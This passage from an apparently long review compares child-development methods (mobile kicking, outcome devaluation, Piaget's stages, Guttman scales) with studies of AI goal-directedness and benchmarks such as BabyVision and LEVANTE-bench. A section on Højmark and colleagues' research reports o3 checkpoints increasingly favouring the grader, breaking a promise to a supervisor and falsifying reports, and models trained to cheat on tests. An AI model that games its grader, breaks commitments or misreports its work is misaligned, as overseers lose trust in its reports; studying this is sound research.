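In the second phase, which is the control, the experimenter turned the mobile and the infants moved 34 per cent less. They should have moved more if infants kick because a moving mobile excites them. They remained subdued for the first minute with the ribbons attached, then nearly doubled their movement by their most active minute. Their peak activity did not change significantly after the experimenter detached the ribbons (p = 0.19). Sloan and Kelso think the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to get it going again.

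The infants' pauses were also unexpected. One infant, for example, would kick, freeze while the mobile turned and start again once it stopped. Florida Atlantic University's *That A-Ha Moment*, an article on the research, explains that infants who were only responding to the motion should have kicked more instead of waiting. Sloan and Kelso add that an infant who never stopped moving could not learn whether the mobile would turn by itself.

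However, the pauses have a simpler explanation. If a turning mobile makes infants freeze, and the mobile stops when they freeze, they will alternate between moving and pausing even if they have discovered nothing. The correlation between the tied foot and the mobile (r = 0.73, against 0.52 for the free foot) is also weak evidence, because the apparatus makes the mobile follow the tied foot.

Sudden changes in activity may be more revealing. Sloan and Kelso examined infants whose movement increased by at least 150 per cent between the first minute with the ribbons and their most active minute. The sharpest increase came early in some infants, midway in others and late in the rest. Activity rose most in the early group (281 per cent on average, against 175 and 151). One boy doubled his activity within a minute, while one girl was still speeding up slowly after six. The usual criterion would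 have put them in the same category because it compares only overall activity with and without the ribbons. But 16 infants is a small sample to divide into three groups, and the detailed evidence for a sudden transition comes from that one boy. Even a clear burst of kicking shows only that his behaviour changed abruptly. He may have realised that he controlled the mobile, but other explanations are possible.

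An AI experiment can isolate the effect of control more precisely, because a researcher can copy the subject. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) tested 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all 16 pairs, the copy with control later learned a new task faster. If control made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 65,000. The result shows that control over rewards affected later learning, but not whether the model represented itself as having control.

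### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation tests whether a subject acts in order to get a particular result. The researcher trains the subject to perform an action for a reward, makes the reward worthless, and then checks whether the subject stops. The action is goal-directed if the subject stops and a habit if the subject continues.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the method with rats in the early 1980s. The rats pressed a lever for food pellets, and the researchers then gave them an aversion to the pellets away from the lever. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as before. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a learner stores one value for pressing and adjusts it after every press:

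new value = old value + *α*(reward − old value)

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If each press earns a reward of 1, the stored value approaches 1. Making the food worthless somewhere else does not change the stored value, so the learner keeps pressing. A goal-directed learner instead works out the value when it needs it:

value of pressing = probability that pressing brings food × current value of food

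If the probability is 0.9, the value of pressing falls from 0.9 to 0 as soon as the food becomes worthless.

A subject can pass the test without planning its actions step by step. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that it can instead store a summary of what usually follows each action and combine that with what those outcomes are currently worth. To distinguish this from planning, researchers have to change what an action leads to as well as what the result is worth.

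Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, adapted the method for 42 three- and four-year-olds, with cartoons instead of food:

1. A touchscreen shows a red butterfly, a green one or both. Touching one butterfly plays clips from one cartoon series, and touching the other plays clips from another. Each clip takes between one and five touches, and the child sees about ten clips of each cartoon.
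2. The butterflies disappear, and the computer plays three clips from one of the cartoons five times over, to make the child tire of it.
3. Both butterflies return for a minute, but touching them no longer plays anything.

The missing clips are essential to the test. If the clips still played, a child could touch a butterfly, find its clip boring and switch to the other. Without them, the child has to remember which butterfly played which cartoon and combine this with how much they now want to see each cartoon.

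Half of the children had seen both butterflies throughout training and could choose between them. In the test, they touched the butterfly for the less familiar cartoon significantly more than the other one (p = 0.001). The other children had seen one butterfly at a time, and touched both at similar rates. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.044), although they had seen nearly the same number of clips and gone through the same devaluation. Confusion at seeing two butterflies does not alone explain the second group's result, since both groups touched the butterfly for the less familiar cartoon about equally often.

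Klossek and colleagues suggest that choosing helped because the children could see that a cartoon did not appear when they touched the other butterfly. Children of the same age passed or failed depending on how they had learned the action. A failure therefore shows only that this action was not goal-directed after this training; the child may still be able to act for a goal. An earlier study by Klossek and colleagues found that children aged two to four could pass after choice training.

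Failing a devaluation test can also mean that the outcome is still attractive. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Long training also doesn't reliably produce habits in people. One group reported that it did in adults, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments that failed to produce habits, including two that used that group's task.

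### A devaluation test for an AI agent

Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of this test for a language-model agent. They want to compare theories of compulsive behaviour, but the same experiment would show whether an agent's action depends on its outcome. Combined with Klossek and colleagues' use of two outcomes, it could run as follows:

1. Train an agent by rewards to press two buttons. One earns a red token and the other a blue one, and each token is worth a point.
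2. Make two identical copies of the trained agent.
3. Take the buttons away and give both copies the same number of free tokens. For one copy, red tokens are now worth nothing. For the other, both colours keep their value.
4. Return the buttons and record which one each copy presses, without giving any tokens or points.
5. Test whether each copy still knows which button earns which token.

If the copy with worthless red tokens chooses blue 80 per cent of the time and the other copy does so 50 per cent of the time, devaluation has shifted the choice by 30 percentage points. The other copy is needed because the free tokens might change an agent's preferences even if they kept their value. If the shift is close to zero, the last step helps to show whether the agent has forgotten which button earns red, and so cannot avoid it, or remembers and still presses it out of habit.

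Schulz and Scheuber also allow researchers to tell the agent that red tokens are now worthless, which is easier than the silent method. But a model that is good at following instructions may then avoid red simply because it has read the sentence, so the silent method better tests whether training made the action goal-directed. They also recommend a "told copy", an untrained agent that reads a description of the whole training history. If it makes the same choices, the description alone is enough to produce them.

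An even more direct test would silence the part of the network that links a cue to a response. Habitual pressing should then become sensitive to the outcome's value again. This only works in a network where researchers can tell that part from the parts that represent outcomes.

Schulz and Scheuber have not run the devaluation experiment, but other researchers have run it on much simpler, simulated learners. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes one that learned to press a lever and collect food worth 1. The researchers then paired the food with poison, lowering its value to −1. As indirect evidence for language models, Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of which actions led to which outcomes.

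*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a language-model agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But keys also influenced its path when there was nothing to unlock. The paper suggests that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, an observer is supposed to be surprised when an agent fetches an unnecessary key, so an observer that passed this task might predict the language-model agent's behaviour badly.

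If researchers ran the devaluation test at successive checkpoints, the score might fall rather than rise. An agent might press to get the outcome early in training and press out of habit later, as Adams's rats did. A falling score would then reflect practice with that action, and the agent might still pursue other outcomes flexibly.

### How much of its ability an agent uses

An agent may care about an outcome, in the sense of the devaluation test, and still make little effort to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this second quality. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has to achieve a goal that it has been given:

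goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average of 15 cm, and the agent measures blocks well enough that it could average 17 cm. If it averages 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over chance, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A value of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, even if they are poor.

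The hard part is estimating what the agent could do. Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the task separately. In one part, the model could measure a single block as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10 per cent each time, and had to estimate its height. The researchers recorded how far off its estimates were, then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it judged tallest.

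In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they also had to build the towers while a program replaced 20 per cent of their actions with random ones and often interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them.

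The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something general about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on one task, but it still performed well below its capability.

This measure is the ratio of performance to competence, so it captures the gap between them that most tests try to remove. But a low score can have causes other than a lack of effort. A model may fail to work out how the parts of a task fit together, and for three of the four tasks the researchers had to hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. Developers may also have trained a model to finish quickly, so stopping after one measurement could serve a different goal. The models tested are now old, and the researchers could not systematically test the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the results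 of their own actions.

The ratio could be useful for following a model through training, because an increase in ability alone would not raise it, but it would be unreliable at early checkpoints. If a model using its full ability would average only 15.1 cm, the denominator is 0.1 cm, and a chance difference of 0.05 cm changes the ratio by 0.5.

### Following a goal through one training run

The researcher set all of these goals, but training can also give a model a goal that nobody intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a program that earned rewards for collecting a coin in a game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Because the object and its location were paired, as in Woodward's experiment,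 nobody could tell from the program's success whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

A language model's training can confuse two goals in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another model, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers intend. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separates the two by changing what the model has learned about the grader:

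1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, which say that the grader prefers one coding style and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

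The choice of style, such as single or double quotation marks, did not affect whether the code worked. The documents described only each authority's preferences, not how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate a described behaviour. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and choose the answer the evaluator seemed to want.

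The measure is the difference in log-odds between the copies:

gap = log-odds of the style when the grader prefers it − log-odds of the style when the grader prefers the alternative

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three pairs of styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law.

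Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late in training, whichever authority the researchers compared the grader with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This is a useful control, because a checkpoint that had only become better at absorbing documents should have responded more strongly to all the authorities. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and less certain on the other two.

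Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
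|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In base-2 log-odds, the gap grew from about 1.1 to 6.1. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

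Unlike in outcome devaluation, the reward in this experiment keeps its value, and only the action that seems to earn it changes. The closest method in animal research is contingency degradation, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes. An animal trained to press a lever for food starts to receive the food whether or not it presses, and it presses less if it had been pressing to get the food. Both methods test whether a subject acts on what it has learned about an action's consequences.

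To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. For one style, cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

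Of the studies of agency described here, this one comes closest to following a child's development, since it tests the same learner at successive stages. But it covers only one training run, and four checkpoints are too few to show whether the change was gradual or sudden. Training on documents may also change the model in ways other than what it learns about the grader. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the method to work reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the documents had little effect. Even a large gap does not show whether the model wants high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else.

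### The objection that goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (August 2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a definition under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues the goal as well as possible. Their example is a mouse that may or may not want the cheese in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good, including wandering at random, so anything the mouse does fits the goal perfectly.

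Comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve deals with cases like this. Without cheese, the mouse's actual score, its best possible score and the score it would get by moving at random are all the same. Everitt and colleagues' formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer, which is appropriate because the maze provides no evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could help here.

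Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Researchers can test these possibilities by swapping the cheese for another kind or feeding the mouse first, but someone can always propose a finer distinction that they have not tested. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, the first could run away from the cheese as a bluff, so the researcher also has to model what each mouse expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a researcher's formal model fits the system.

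This is a good reason not to claim that a test has found the one true goal of a child or a model, but researchers can still compare stated alternatives. Woodward's infants responded more to a change of object than to a change of place. The late o3 checkpoint followed the grader more than OpenAI's leadership, and did so more strongly than the early checkpoint. Other researchers can repeat these comparisons and might get a different answer, which makes the comparisons objective in the sense that matters for an experiment. Researchers still choose the alternatives, though, and may leave out the best description. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an authority they did not include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does.

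### Rating scales of agency

A rating scale can grade how independently a system behaves without naming a particular goal. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, including social agency, creativity and forming goals. Each system gets one set of scores for when a user is engaged with it and another for when it is idle. To score 4 or more while idle, a system must stay active without prompts, schedules or outside events to trigger it.

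Removing the triggers is a sensible control, but the scores are weak evidence. Presgraves was the only person who rated the six systems, and also developed the top scorer, a companion program called Airi. Airi scored 3.86 out of 5 while idle, and no other system scored above 1.86. Presgraves had observed Airi for about 11 months but rated the others mainly from documentation.

The idle scores also depend heavily on what developers build around a model. A program that runs a language model at regular intervals and gives it access to its saved memories can produce activity that the same model would not show in an ordinary chatbot. A higher score for a new version may therefore reflect a new timer or memory system, with no change in what the model learned during training.

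## Comparing models with children's ages and stages

An agency score of 3.86 out of 5 means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. Age is more familiar, and researchers sometimes say that a model performs like a six-year-old or a 20-year-old. They match the model's test score to the age at which people usually get that score. The match does not show whether the model acquired its abilities in the same order as children, so researchers have to test that separately. A model might follow the children's order at a very different pace, or get the same total score as a six-year-old by passing different tasks.

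### Piaget's stages

Many of these comparisons take their order from Piaget, who divided cognitive development into four stages:

| Stage | Approximate age | Typical achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Birth to 2 | Searching for a hidden object |
| Preoperational | 2 to 7 | Using words and pretend play to stand for things |
| Concrete operational | 7 to 11 | Knowing that the amount of water stays the same when someone pours it into a taller, thinner glass |
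| Formal operational | From about 11 | Testing possible causes one at a time |

Piaget thought the ages for each stage were approximate but the order of the stages was fixed. He believed that each stage builds on the one before, and that a child at a given stage reasons in a similar way about many subjects.

Later psychologists found that children often succeed earlier when the task makes more sense to them. Piaget tested whether children know that rearranging things does not change their number by setting out two equal rows of counters and then spreading one out. Younger children tend to say the longer row now has more. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty" teddy bear disturb the row, apparently by accident, and far more four- to six-year-olds said the rows were still equal. When an adult changes the row on purpose and then repeats the question, children may think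 the adult expects a different answer.

Progress is also less uniform than the stages suggest. A child may understand that rearranging objects doesn't change their number years before understanding that reshaping an object doesn't change its volume. Piaget described such delays but never fully explained them. Siegler's work on arithmetic showed children using old and new strategies side by side, which does not fit a sudden move to a new way of thinking. Many adults use formal operational reasoning only in subjects they know well, and schooling strongly affects whether they use it. The stages are therefore a poor standard for assigning ages to a model's abilities, but researchers can still test whether particular abilities come in a fixed order.

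### Testing an order with a Guttman scale

In the 1940s Louis Guttman worked out a way to test whether tasks form a sequence. If task B requires the ability that task A measures, few subjects should pass B but fail A. When several tasks form such a sequence, the number of tasks a subject passes shows which ones they passed.

In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale of this kind for social understanding. Its five tasks, from easiest to hardest, test whether a child understands that:

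1. two people can want different things;
2. two people can believe different things, when the child does not know who is right;
3. someone who has not looked inside a box does not know what is in it;
4. someone can have a false belief about what is in a box;
5. someone can feel one thing and show another.

Five tasks allow 32 patterns of passes and failures, of which only six fit the scale. Of the 75 children Wellman and Liu tested, aged three to five, 60 had one of those six. The table shows how four imaginary subjects might do:

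| Subject | Desires | Beliefs | Knowledge | False belief | Hidden emotion | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 3 |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 4 |
| D | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |

A, B and C fit the scale. D passed three tasks, so they should have been the three easiest, but D's results differ from that pattern on four of the five tasks. A common summary is the coefficient of reproducibility:

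1 − (number of errors / number of results) = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8

Researchers usually want at least 0.9, and Wellman and Liu's children reached 0.96.

A consistent order does not prove that one ability makes the next possible. Nearly everyone learns to walk before learning to read, but reading does not require walking. The order can also depend on experience. Children in the United States and Australia usually pass the task about different beliefs before the one about knowledge, while children in China and Iran usually do the reverse.

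A researcher can apply the scale to many finished models or to the checkpoints of a single model. OLMo 2 13B followed a plausible order on two tasks, learning to track where objects were before it improved on false beliefs. But each task needs many items, because a model that guesses between two answers will pass half the time and produce patterns like D's by luck.

### What an age equivalent assumes

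B and D both passed three tasks, so they would get the same age equivalent, the age at which the average child gets that score. For example, if children average 12 points at age six and 16 at age seven, a score of 14 has an age equivalent of six and a half.

Children's abilities tend to improve together, so someone who knows the age equivalent of a child like B can make a fair guess about which tasks the child passed, and even about abilities the test did not cover. The same guess about D would be wrong for four of the five tasks. A model that passes late tasks and fails early ones is like D, and its average does not describe any real child.

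Age is also a poor unit where scores hardly change with age. Suppose the average score on a 100-question test rises from 90 at age 15 to 92 at age 20. One more correct answer then adds two and a half years to a model's "age". Psychologists know these problems from testing children and generally prefer to report how a child compares with others of the same age. They can't do that for a model, because it has no age group.

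### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Eliza Kosoy and colleagues gave classic developmental experiments to LaMDA, a Google language model. Its responses resembled children's on tasks of social understanding, but were very different on tasks about objects and actions, theory of mind and especially causes. The researchers suggested that language may be enough to learn social understanding, while the other abilities may require a learner to explore the world for itself. Comparing abilities separately was more informative than assigning the model a single age would have been.

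CogLM, a 2024 benchmark of 1,220 questions on ten abilities, based on Piaget's theory, rated GPT-4's abilities as comparable to those of a 20-year-old. The rating is based only on written questions, so it doesn't cover abilities that 20-year-olds have but the test left out, such as finding a way through a crowded room. Around that age, a few answers can also change the result by years.

In the same year, Raj Sanjay Shah, Khushi Bhardwaj and Sashank Varma studied developmental alignment, the degree to which a model's course of improvement during training resembles children's. They tested the available checkpoints of ten families of language models on number, language, concepts and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They found that models of all sizes went through a period in which they resembled human development most closely, after which further training improved their predictions of text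 but not the resemblance.

That result is a reason not to assume that the most capable checkpoint is the best model of a child. But a checkpoint can closely resemble people on several tests even if the model didn't learn the abilities in the order children do. To check this, a researcher can record the training step at which the model masters each task and compare the ranking with the ages at which children master the same tasks. If children master four tasks in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model masters them in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, the Spearman rank correlation is 0.8.

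### Early and late abilities in 230 models

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, asked whether models that process images and text have the abilities that children acquire first. They wrote 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities that they assigned to three of Piaget's stages. They treated the preoperational stage as a transition with no new abilities. They tested 230 models, 25 of them proprietary, with 11 different prompts, and rotated the answer options to cancel out any preference for a position. Twenty people recruited online provided the human scores.

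These are some of the results for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | Stage assigned | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Continuity of objects | Sensorimotor | 79% | 63% | 64% |
| Perceptual constancy | Sensorimotor | 91% | 81% | 88% |
| Taking another's visual perspective | Concrete operational | 92% | 43% | 55% |
| Intuitive physics | Concrete operational | 92% | 59% | 75% |
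| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Mechanical reasoning | Formal operational | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| Tool use | Formal operational | 92% | 97% | 98% |

Overall, o1 scored 75 per cent and people scored 87 per cent. It did better than people on intentions and tool use, but 31 percentage points worse on object permanence.

For each ability, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the models' scores to their size. On seven of the nine sensorimotor and concrete operational abilities, scores rose significantly less with size than on the formal operational ones. Larger models did worse on perspective taking. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models are more strongly biased towards the viewpoint from which they see the scene.

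Seven of the 30 models with individually reported scores show the opposite pattern. QVQ-72B, for instance, scored 83 per cent on perspective taking and 31 per cent on intentions. Li and colleagues write that models trained to reason did worse on perspective taking than comparable models without that training. But seven of the eight reasoning models they list beat GPT-4o on it, so some of the scores may be in the wrong columns.

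Li and colleagues also checked whether models that were good at early abilities were good at later ones. Object permanence, continuity and spatial understanding correlated only weakly with most later abilities. Li and colleagues conclude that early abilities support later ones in people but not in models. Correlation tests this only indirectly, because it shows whether two scores rise together across models. A more direct test, using Guttman's method, would be to count how often a model passes a later task but fails the earlier task thought to be necessary for it.

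### The control for shortcuts

A model could do well on mechanical reasoning by recognising familiar pictures. To test for this, Li and colleagues used a method they call "concept hacking". They made altered versions of 45 items, keeping the question but changing the picture so that the opposite answer became correct. One original item shows a bridge that seems to narrow in the distance, and the solver has to recognise this as an effect of perspective. In an altered version, the bridge would have to really narrow. The true-belief control in false-belief studies works the same way.

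Li and colleagues credit a model with the ability if it answers both versions correctly. If it answers only the original correctly, they attribute its success to a shortcut. If it gets the original wrong, they conclude that it lacks the ability even if it gets the altered version right, because the altered version reverses the correct answer and a model could get it right by repeating its mistake.

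Most models did better than chance on both the original and altered items, but worse than people. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered items, while others did the reverse. Unlike people, almost no model did equally well on both. This is good evidence that many of the original scores overstate the models' understanding. But the results had no simple relation to model size, so they do not support the paper's broader claim that larger models progress towards shortcuts instead of understanding. There were also too few pairs, about four per ability, to show which abilities depend most on shortcuts.

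### Which abilities are early?

The contrast between early and late abilities depends on where Li and colleagues placed each one. They put the understanding of intentions in the formal operational stage, which begins at about 11, but infants can infer the goal of a simple reach in their first year. Children also use simple tools long before 11, so neither ability is a late one in children.

By contrast, some of the questions about early abilities are much harder than the tasks given to infants. In one kind of object-permanence question, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around, and the model has to say where the ball is. Baillargeon's infants only had to expect that a hidden box was still there. The adults scored 88 per cent on both object permanence and mechanical reasoning, so they found the questions about the earlier ability no easier.

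Some of the deficit may also come from models failing to use concepts they have. Describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised average accuracy by more than 6 points, and a short description would be unlikely to help that much if a model lacked the concept altogether. Even so, o1 did nearly as well as people on mechanical reasoning but far worse than them at tracking a hidden ball, which would be an unusual combination in a person of any age.

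### BabyVision

The human scores in Li and colleagues' study come from adults, so they cannot show what a child would find easy. Chen, Xie and colleagues compared models with children directly in *Baby Vision* (January 2026). Their benchmark has 388 questions of 22 types, which they developed from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. Tasks include finding two identical shapes, following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and working out how a pattern continues.

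Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7, GPT-5.2 34.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2. The adults got all of the block-counting questions right, but no model got more than 21 per cent. Models also often followed the wrong line after two lines crossed. Chen and colleagues attribute such errors to models turning a picture into words and losing details that are hard to describe, such as the exact curve of an edge.

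They also tested whether models do better when they can draw the answer, as children often do with mazes. The best of three image generators solved 18.3 per cent of 280 adapted questions and none of the mazes. Allowing a drawn answer was therefore not enough for the models to do well, but language may still be an obstacle, because these were different models from the ones that answered in words.

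The comparison with children used only 20 of the questions. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, had 45 minutes to answer them. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

Gemini's score would put its visual age between three and six, but this estimate is very rough. Each question was worth 5 points, so the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds is four questions. Questions in the full benchmark average 26 words, which is a lot for a three-year-old to follow, so the youngest children's scores may understate what they could see. A single age also hides large differences between similar tasks. On the full benchmark, Gemini got 83 per cent of one set of line-following questions right and 13 per cent of another.

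### Have newer models closed the gap?

The overall scores changed quickly. In July 2026 Kimi (2026), the AI service of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published results for newer models that could write and run Python code:

| Model | BabyVision score with Python |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% |

The best score was within 4 points of the adults' average, whereas the best model in January was 44 points behind. The claim that leading models see worse than a three-year-old is based on old results.

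It is less clear that the newer models have acquired the abilities the test was meant to measure. With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or write a program that solves a maze. The January models and the children had no such help. On other visual tests that Kimi reports, the benefit of Python varied widely. Python doubled Claude Fable 5's score on ZeroBench, from 23 to 46 per cent, but raised its score on MMMU-Pro only from 81.2 to 86.5. These results don't establish how much Python raised scores on BabyVision.

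Practice could also explain part of the rise. The questions had been public for six months, and Chen and colleagues had collected another 1,400 similar ones for training. The July results give only total scores, which could hide a few types of question that models still fail. To find out whether the gap has closed, researchers would have to test the new models without Python on unpublished questions of all 22 types, and give children the same questions.

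### LEVANTE-bench

A benchmark from June 2026 has much better data from children. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, used tasks from an international project that measures how children aged 5 to 12 learn and develop. The data came from 1,547 children: 1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. They had given 309,108 answers on six tasks:

- arithmetic and other mathematics;
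- matrix reasoning, or choosing the picture that completes a pattern;
- theory of mind, with stories about beliefs and emotions;
- mental rotation, or telling a turned shape from its mirror image;
- matching a sentence to one of four pictures;
- matching a word to one of four pictures.

The project chose questions to suit each child's level, so a 12-year-old and a 5-year-old might both get 70 per cent right on very different questions. To put them on one scale, the researchers estimated an ability *θ* for each child and a difficulty *δ* for each question. In the basic version,

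probability of a correct answer = exp(*θ* − *δ*) / (1 + exp(*θ* − *δ*))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. The full versions also allow for guessing.

Tan and colleagues tested 19 open models and three commercial ones (GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash). Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in different orders. The models did well at mathematics and language, and larger models generally did better. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question correctly in one analysis. All 22 models scored close to chance on mental rotation.

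A single age can't describe a model that answers every mathematics question correctly but can't tell a rotated shape from its mirror image. However, the test conditions may partly explain the failures. Tan and colleagues limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens per answer, including any reasoning, and shrank the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels. A higher token limit might help with matrix reasoning in particular.

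Prompt wording could also have changed a model's apparent age. In preliminary tests, asking a small Qwen model to think step by step raised its mathematics score from 30 to 57 per cent and lowered its vocabulary score from 72 to 48 per cent.

### Comparing difficulty and errors

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the same things are difficult for models and children. The order of difficulty of the six tasks was more like the children's for more capable models, though no model matched the children as closely as two random halves of the children matched each other. Within each task, the models' accuracy on individual questions correlated only weakly with how easy the questions were for children. Compared with the models, children were relatively good at addition and poor at fractions, while the models had most trouble counting things in a picture. On theory of mind, children found some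 kinds of question harder than others, including those about false beliefs, but the models did about equally well on each kind.

Two subjects can also get the same questions wrong in different ways. Suppose that 60 per cent of children choose the correct picture, 30 per cent choose a similar one and 10 per cent an unrelated one. A model that chooses them 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the time is just as accurate but makes different errors. Tan and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

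*D* = Σ *d*ᵢ log(*d*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

where *d*ᵢ is the share of children who choose option *i* and *m*ᵢ is the model's share. In the example, *D* is about 0.22, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the model's shares matched the children's exactly. The researchers compared each model with children of similar ability to one another, because only the more able children had seen the hardest questions.

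In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the largest models were closest to the most able children and the smallest models to the least able, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the results depended more on the particular model. In mental rotation, the models hardly differed.

Accuracy alone could produce much of the first pattern, even though it looks like a developmental sequence. The divergence includes correct answers, so a model that is usually right will be closer to children who are usually right, even if their few errors are different. Comparing only the wrong answers would separate similarity in errors from similarity in accuracy. In the example, the children chose the similar picture in 75 per cent of their errors, compared with 25 per cent for the model.

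The measure is also very sensitive to options that a model never chooses. To avoid dividing by zero, Tan and colleagues gave each of these a share of one in a trillion. If 10 per cent of children choose such an option, it alone adds about 2.5 to the divergence, more than ten times the difference in the example. But a model with a 10 per cent chance of choosing that option on each attempt has a 35 per cent chance of never choosing it in ten attempts. More attempts or a larger minimum share would make the comparison of errors more reliable.

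### What children's norms are good for

These problems mostly come from converting results into an age, and the children's data are still useful in other ways. Questions that suit children from 5 to 12 cover a wide range of difficulty, so researchers can use them to detect progress in a small model or an early checkpoint that would score zero on a test for experts. Psychologists have also checked that the LEVANTE tasks give consistent results, which developers of AI benchmarks rarely do for their own tests.

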